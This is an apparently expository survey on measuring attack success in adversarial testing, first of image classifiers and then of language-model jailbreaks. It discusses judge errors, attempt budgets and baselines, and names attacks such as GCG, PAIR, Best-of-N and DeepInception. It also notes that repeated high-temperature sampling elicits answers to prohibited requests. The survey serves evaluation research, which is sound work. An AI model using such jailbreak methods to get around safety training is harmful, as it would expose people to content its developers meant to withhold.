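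For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, the search for the smallest workable ε takes ten runs per image. The runs share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 200. The score may therefore understate how well such an attack performs when it can use all 2,000 queries on a single ε.

The tests covered five CIFAR-10 networks with all 10,000 test pictures, and four ImageNet networks with 5,000 pictures. They included 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and from the original code, nearly always with default settings. The final score averages an attack's optimality over the networks for each dataset. (The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but the 510 and 140 that it lists add up to 650.)

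| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Optimality on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD | 92.9% | DDN |
| L-infinity | Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD |

No attack reached 100%, so even the highest-scoring attacks missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found. Attacks given the same number of queries also took different amounts of time. In the L1 norm on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 98% and PDPGD 97.3%, but Auto-PGD took three times as long.

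Nearly all of the top attacks make step length independent of gradient size, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. DeepFault neither makes step length independent of gradient size nor varies its step size, which fits the explanation that its 1% on MNIST came from steps that were too small.

The differences between versions of the same attack were sometimes larger than those between attacks, so a ranking of generators applies only to the particular programs tested. In the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version starts the search from five random points instead of one, so it used up its queries before it had tried smaller perturbation budgets. The introduction to *AttackBench* mentions five programming errors, and the results describe three, all of which cause crashes. One version of DeepFool,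 for example, crashes if an image has a label outside the expected range.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) adds no new experiments but explains why these faults matter outside research. The European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and a certificate would mean little if it relied on a weak or broken attack. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor write that faulty evaluations might have inflated published results, and that the findings could lead to a complete re-evaluation of the state of the art.

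The benchmark covers only attacks that use gradients, which leaves out DeepHunter and most generators that synthesise images. Its scores are also relative to the attacks tested, so adding a stronger attack can change every other score even though the other attacks have not changed.

### Combining attacks under one query budget

In July 2026, several of the same researchers addressed two further limits of the benchmark in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark judges each attack alone, although different attacks do best on different images. It also gives every attack the same query budget, although some gain almost nothing after their first 100 or 200 queries.

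Scionis and colleagues combine attacks into a set that shares a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Their algorithm starts with an empty set and, at each step, gives more queries to the attack that raises average optimality most per added query. It stops when the budget runs out or no attack raises the average further. They chose the sets on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, and the average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

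The result of the comparison with AutoAttack depends on the measure. In the L-infinity norm, the team with 12,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13 networks. At the single limit that robustness rankings normally use, it did so on only 5 of 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. This is unsurprising, since AutoAttack was built for a single limit. AutoAttack also used fewer queries than the team, averaging between 192 and 6,691 per picture depending on the network, because it stops working on a picture once it succeeds. The evidence for the teams is stronger in the L2 norm, where a team with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of 13 networks.

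Scionis and colleagues also measured how much the ranking of networks depends on the limit ε. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as ε changed. Ranking by area avoids choosing one ε, but they warn that it can't show whether a network is stronger against small changes or large ones.

They also suggest a way to save computing time. More queries can only reveal smaller failures, so they can never make a network look stronger. If a new network under 4,000 queries already looks weaker at every ε than an old one under 12,000, it will still look weaker after the remaining 8,000 queries. Likewise, if generator A with 4,000 queries has a higher success rate than B with 12,000 at every perturbation budget, giving A another 8,000 can't reduce its lead, as long as A keeps the smallest failure it has found.

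### How large should the search budget be?

A search budget can change a ranking just as a perturbation budget can, so comparisons should hold it equal too. *GRAPE* (2026), which presents a search method for problems with many variables, reports the success rate under a fixed number of queries and the number of queries needed for the first success. It also plots success against queries to show how quickly each method gets results when queries take time or cost money.

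Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether a search has finished. If the success rate rises, the original number was too small. They write that with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, attacks that use gradients usually finish within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whereas attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. A shared budget of 2,000 queries would therefore be ample for most generators that use gradients and far too small for many that don't. That budget is fair for comparing what generators find within 2,000 queries, but a tester who wants to know how many weaknesses each can eventually find should let both run until their results level off.

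### Shared budgets in software testing

No benchmark as large as *AttackBench* seems to exist for software-testing generators, but some smaller studies hold part of the set-up constant. Maryam and colleagues used the same search algorithm with three kinds of generative model: a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. Each started from 100 seeds, had up to 250 rounds per seed with 25 candidate images per round, and stopped at its first failure. Differences in the results therefore can't come from the search algorithm.

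Every test was run with two initial step sizes. The small step was 1/10,000 of the range of values in each model's latent vector, the list of numbers from which it builds a picture, and the large step was 1/1,000 of that range. The table shows the MNIST results. The last column counts failures that two people judged valid and that still showed the seed's digit.

| Model | Initial step | Correctly classified seeds | Seeds with a failure | Failures that people confirmed |
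|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Small | 99 | 4 | 2 |
| GAN | Small | 99 | 8 | 5 |
| Diffusion | Small | 87 | 44 | 6 |
| VAE | Large | 99 | 99 | 36 |
| GAN | Large | 99 | 96 | 42 |
| Diffusion | Large | 87 | 87 | 12 |

With the small step, the diffusion model's DDR is 51%, over six times the GAN's 8%. With the large step, all three generators have DDRs between 97% and 100%, so the DDR is no longer much use for ranking them. At that step size, the GAN has the lowest DDR but the most failures confirmed by human checks, and the diffusion model has by far the fewest confirmed failures.

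The algorithm doubled the step size whenever a round brought no improvement, so a search that started with small changes could end with large ones. The only fixed limit was that each number had to stay within the range seen in training. The models also created different seeds. For ImageNet's teddy bear class, the network recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 seeds as teddy bears, so the VAE's DDR of 100% represents 14 failures, compared with 85 for the GAN.

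The same number of rounds can also take very different amounts of time. On average, the VAE took 0.27 milliseconds to generate an MNIST picture, and the diffusion model took 961 milliseconds. Generating the 6,250 pictures for 250 rounds, at 25 pictures per round, would take less than two seconds with the VAE and about 100 minutes with the diffusion model.

*DreamTest* (2026) compares methods for testing software agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator. Running the simulator takes the most computation, so every method gets the same number of runs to confirm the failures it predicts. The study counts novel failures, excluding exact repeats of known ones, and then counts distinct kinds of failing behaviour. The second count serves the same purpose as clustering misclassified pictures.

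### Sanity checks

Equal budgets don't help if one of the generators is broken. Carlini and colleagues wrote their checks for people who test defences, but most of them also work for comparing generators. Besides a success rate that never falls as the perturbation budget grows, they expect the following:

- With no limit on the size of changes, the success rate reaches 100%.
- Random noise of the same size succeeds less often than the generator. They suggest trying at least 10,000 noise patterns per picture.
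- A method with access to gradients does better than one without, and on almost every individual picture, not only on average.
- The reported distances are possible. The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar picture with another label is less than 9. An attack with a larger median would do better to swap each digit for that picture.

A result in *AttackBench* shows why it is useful to test an attack with no limit on the size of the change. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* introduced an attack that, in the L1 norm, succeeded on close to 100% of pictures for every network tested. In *AttackBench*, a library's version of the same attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 pictures in that norm, even with no such limit. The networks and query limits differed, but an attack that can make changes of any size should not miss 62% of the pictures, so the most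 likely causes are the code, its starting points or too few queries.

The 100% rule does not hold for every test generator. A generator that can only rotate or blur a picture can't turn it into every other possible picture, so it may fall short of 100% even when it works perfectly. Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that following it unthinkingly could do harm.

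### Generators that share no norm

Pixel norms are poor measures of rotations, fog, rain and the changes that generative models make. Within one kind of change, a natural unit can replace the norm. For example, a tester can compare two generators that rotate pictures by limiting both to 15 degrees. But there is no obvious way to convert degrees of rotation into density of fog, or either into a change in brightness.

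One substitute is to measure how different two pictures look. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) places corruptions such as blur on a continuous scale of visible change and compares networks with people along it. The study found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier work had, especially for blur, and warns that testing only part of the scale can bias the result. It also found groups of corruptions that affect human perception in similar ways, so a tester might not need a separate human experiment for each corruption. Perceptual measures that rely on a neural network, such as LPIPS, are easier to compute but miss differences that the network fails to detect.

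Distance in a generative model's latent space is another option, but only for comparing search methods that use the same model, because equal distances in different models refer to different spaces. In the study by Maryam and colleagues, an MNIST image corresponded to 100 latent numbers in the GAN and 16,384 in the diffusion model. Random noise of size δ on every number has a typical length of δ times the square root of the number count, which is 10δ in the GAN and 128δ in the diffusion model. Even within one model, equal latent distances can produce very different visible changes.

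The most direct substitute is to ask people. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for doing this with attacks that are not bounded by a pixel norm. In a study with 346 participants, people could tell altered images from real ones for all six attacks tested, three that alter colours and three that use diffusion models. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images for only four of the six, so it could serve as a cheap first screen but not as a replacement for people.

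Being undetectable is a stricter standard than most software testers need, since a visibly edited picture can still be a valid test. For testers, a better common scale would be how often people still give a changed picture its seed's label. A comparison could go as follows:

1. Make pictures with each generator at several strengths, and keep all of them, whether or not the network fails.
2. Ask people to label a random sample at each strength.
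3. Find the greatest strength at which people still give the seed's label for, say, 95% of the pictures.
4. Compare the generators' success rates at those strengths.

If people reached 95% at rotations of up to 25 degrees and at a fog density of up to 0.3, for example, these two limits would count as equal. The 95% is as arbitrary as any single ε, so it would be better to repeat the comparison at several levels and plot a curve. People would still have to check the failures, because a search for mistakes tends to find the ambiguous pictures among the other 5%. The main drawback is the amount of human labelling, since every generator needs its own set of labels at every strength.

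### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares generators should report:

- the formula for each rate, including what the denominator counts;
- the number of seeds, how the researchers chose them, and whether every generator used the same ones;
- the norm, the limit and the brightness scale, with sizes measured on the saved pictures;
- success curves over a range chosen in advance, and not only the rate at one limit;
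- the median smallest distance, counting misses as infinite, and the share of seeds without a failure;
- the limit on queries per seed, the stopping rule, the running time including any training, and the success rate with twice the queries;
- the version and settings of each tool, and how much tuning each received;
- the variation between repeated runs;
- the share of failures that people judged valid with the label unchanged, and the number of distinct kinds of failure;
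- for generators without a common norm, the unit of strength and the method used to match it.

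## Attack success rate in tests of language models

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, trace attack success rate to early work on image classifiers and write that researchers later adopted it for language models. Between the two, researchers attacked text classifiers, for example by changing a few words of a review so that a network mistook praise for criticism. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) defines the rate for such attacks as the share of all perturbed texts that the network misclassifies, the same fraction as for altered images.

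Text has no standard norm for measuring the size of a change, so researchers set rules instead, for example that an altered text must keep its meaning and grammar. The strictness of these rules affected the success rate much as a perturbation budget does. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), stricter rules cut the rate from over 80% to under 20%. One attack, TextFooler, had also appeared stronger than another, GeneticAttack, because it enforced the rules more loosely.

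Many tests now concern jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer a request that it would normally refuse. The tester starts with a list of prohibited requests as seeds. An attack turns each request into one or more prompts, and the model answers them. A judge, which is the oracle in this kind of test, then decides whether an answer counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or, increasingly, another language model.

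A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to resemble the original request, and there is no agreed measure of how far an attack has changed it. A small change to an image is reason to believe that the correct label is still the same, but the judge of a jailbreak has to compare the answer with the original request.

The answers also vary from run to run, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. When it is above zero, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that a tester therefore has to consider a distribution of possible answers.

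### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. It compares the problem to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive with a new treatment and 40% with the old one, but doctors followed the first group for two years and the second for three. The difference in survival rates is then weak evidence that the new treatment is better.

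They argue that attack success rates can be compared only under two conditions. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. To meet the first condition, a tester has to state what counts as success, which population of requests the test set represents, and what the attacker may do, including the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also find the name misleading, because the rate usually counts requests rather than attacks. A request often counts as a success if at least one attempt works, which makes the rate a defect detection rate, as that term is used in image testing.

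One example is a published comparison of two attacks on the same Llama 2 model, which reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while GCG had only one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so one can't tell from the two rates which attack is better.

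Chouldechova and colleagues then took 49 answers to each of 100 unmodified requests at many settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more of the requests had some chance of success. Repeated attempts help most when that chance is spread evenly across requests, as with the fragile seeds in the earlier example.

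The second condition can fail when a test includes harmless requests. One widely used set of 160 supposedly prohibited requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. Like an image with the wrong label, a harmless request can raise the success rate even when the model behaves correctly.

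### How judge errors change the rate

The judge can also be wrong. Let a be the true success probability. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as successes. With one answer per request,

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term covers the real successes that the judge labels correctly, and the second covers its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, with a = 0.5, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The table shows the calculation for 100 answers from each system, using error rates derived from those published figures.

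| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Other answers that it wrongly counts | 8 | 15 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |

System B looks less safe only because the judge makes more false alarms and misses fewer successes on its answers. If the error rates are known, a tester can rearrange the formula to recover the true value:

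a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. The tester needs the judge's error rates for each system separately, and for each attack if the attacks lead to different kinds of answer. If the error rates were the same for every system and attack, and TPR were higher than FPR, the judge's errors would shrink the measured differences between systems but would not change their ranking.

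The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the scores were 64% and 36%.

### How accurate are the judges?

Early studies often counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which can badly overstate how well an attack works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model. An attack using low-resource languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when judged by a list of refusal phrases, but in only 4 (2.7%) when judged by a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. This attack ranked first under the phrase list and last under the language model. On one of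 the models, 31 of 50 selected answers only repeated the request in English.

Newer judges can do much better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two collections of 400 and 330 answers. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of the answers, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate on the second collection, but over a third of the successes it reported were false. Its accuracy was still high because most of the answers in that collection were not successes.

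Other studies are less encouraging. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers. A dedicated classifier recognised 97.4% of the real successes, while three general language models recognised between 6% and 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges did only slightly better than chance on answers to attacks. But that study included only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Its results therefore don't contradict Mu's, and they apply more to disputed successes than to all answers.

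*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. In the example above, precision for system A is 38/46, so the corrected rate is 38%, below the true 50%. Dividing the 38% by the TPR gives 50%.

Even the simple correction changed the ranking in one comparison in the same study, where the Best-of-N attack had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the judge can make a mistake on each one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 independent answers to each request, even if every answer were harmless.

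### Requiring success more than once

A stricter rule is to count a success only if the judge gives the same verdict several times. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, May 2026) tested this rule with four attacks, five open-weight models and two judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. For the attack PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

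The whole fall in the rate came from randomness in the judge. With the judge's temperature at zero, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same rate as requiring one. The model under test was still at a temperature of 0.5, so new answers would probably have varied. This suggests the judge was scoring the same saved answer each time. If so, the fall shows how often the judge changed its verdict and is little evidence of whether an attack would work again. A judge at temperature zero can still give the same wrong verdict every time.

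Borderline answers are the most likely to be excluded when an attack must receive ten harmful verdicts in a row to count as a success. An answer that the judge flags as harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of meeting that requirement (0.9¹⁰).

Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the ten-verdict rule during the attacks' search, accepting a prompt only after it had worked on ten separate tries. This raised the attack success rate under the same rule by 12 to 30 percentage points compared with accepting a prompt after one success. But the stricter search can use more queries, which may explain part of the improvement.

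The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The paper gives the number of prompts as 1,000 in one place and ten in another. Nearly all the published changes are even numbers of percentage points, which would fit ten prompts run five times each, since each of the 50 results would then change the rate by two points. With 50 independent results, a measured rate of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

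Whether to require one success or several depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one harmful answer, but a developer checking whether a repair worked needs prompts that succeed reliably.

### A ranking that depended on the number of attempts

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that changing the attempt budgets reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna. They used the same 50 requests and the same language-model judge in both comparisons.

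| | Original budgets | Revised budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting: answers per request | Up to 25 | Up to 5 |
| Rewriting: success rate | 64% | 16% |
| DeepInception: answers per request | 1 | 5 |
| DeepInception: success rate | 32% | 66% |

Rewriting led by 32 points at first and then trailed by 50 points. For DeepInception, extra attempts are enough to explain the rise. If every request had a 32% chance of success per answer, five independent answers would give an attack success rate of 85%. The measured rate of 66% is lower, as expected if some requests are much harder than others.

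The drop for rewriting is harder to interpret because the revised version ran one search instead of five, which gave it fewer starting points as well as fewer answers. Rewriting also makes extra calls to the model, so methods that receive the same number of answers may not use the same amount of computation. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and claim no statistical significance. Still, either published ranking would have misled readers if reported without its budgets.

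### Unmodified requests need the same number of tries

A success rate also needs a baseline measured without an attack. Many studies send each unmodified request once and compare the result with an attack that had many tries. To show why this is unfair, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 unmodified requests 100 times, at a common default temperature of 0.8.

| Judge | Unmodified, 1 answer | Best of the eight attacks | Unmodified, 100 answers |
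|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Language model with scoring rules | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Sending each unmodified request 100 times scored higher than the best attack according to every judge. The attacks had far fewer answers per request, so this doesn't show that they are useless. To measure how much an attack adds, a tester should give the unmodified requests the same number of tries and the same settings. An attack with five answers per request needs a five-answer baseline as well as the usual one-answer baseline.

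Judge error could account for some of the 50%. If the judge scored all 100 answers separately, a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce that figure with no real successes. An informal check by hand found successes for about 42% of the requests, so most of the reported successes were probably real.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect with 160 unmodified requests. When Llama 2 was sampled 50 times per request at a very high temperature, it gave at least one answer that the judge rated successful for 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks with about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the attack added little beyond repeated sampling.

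### Reporting the rate beside a baseline

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, released its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 in October 2026. The benchmark tests eight open-weight systems with 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard. Each system answers every request in its original form, which provides the baseline, and again after an attack has changed it. The generation settings and automated judges are the same in both conditions. The benchmark includes 12 attacks but reports results for 11, because the judges could not handle one of them properly.

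Maple and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of answers under attack that violate the benchmark's safety standard. Unlike the rates above, this one counts answers, so using 11 attacks per request doesn't automatically raise it. They also report the share of unsafe answers without an attack, and call the difference between the two rates the resilience gap.

| Hazard | Unsafe without an attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap in percentage points |
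|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The attack success rates for violent crimes and sexual content are only one percentage point apart, but compared with the baselines, attacks greatly increased the rate of unsafe answers about violent crimes and slightly reduced it for sexual content. However, each baseline comes from only 192 answers (24 requests to each of eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

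Three of the five larger systems had negative gaps, while the three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. Maple and colleagues suggest that a larger system may recognise an attack and refuse, or that some systems may fail to understand the altered prompt. The judge may also fail to understand the answer. The current results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

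Judge error is a serious problem for this benchmark. On human-labelled answers, the judges missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers. At those error rates, they would be expected to flag at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every answer were safe. The measured rate under attack was only 18.65%, so the error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. The human-labelled answers may have been unusually hard to judge.

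Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of false alarms only if they are equally common in both conditions. Suppose 7% of answers are truly unsafe both with and without an attack, and the judge correctly flags 83.6% of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers to plain requests but 12% of the safe answers under attack, the measured rates are 10.5% and 17.0%. The gap of 6.5 points would come entirely from the judge's errors. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that answers under attack are harder to assess, so a good test would measure the judge's errors separately for each condition.

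### Which lessons carry over from image testing

The denominator matters as much for language models as for images. A rate of 50% of requests after 100 tries can't be compared with a rate of 18.65% of single answers. Repeated attempts affect the rate as they do for images, but here each attempt also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Baselines need more care in tests of language models than in tests of image classifiers. An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so a tester can remove the pictures it already gets wrong. But a language model may refuse a request once and answer it on the fortieth try, so one refusal doesn't show that the request would keep failing without an attack.

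Attack success on language models cannot be plotted against perturbation size, because there is no agreed way to measure that size. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of attempts instead. This curve would distinguish a model that almost never gives a harmful answer from one that rarely does but eventually will. As with image generators, the same number of attempts can require very different amounts of computation, so a fair comparison would also report the total computation.
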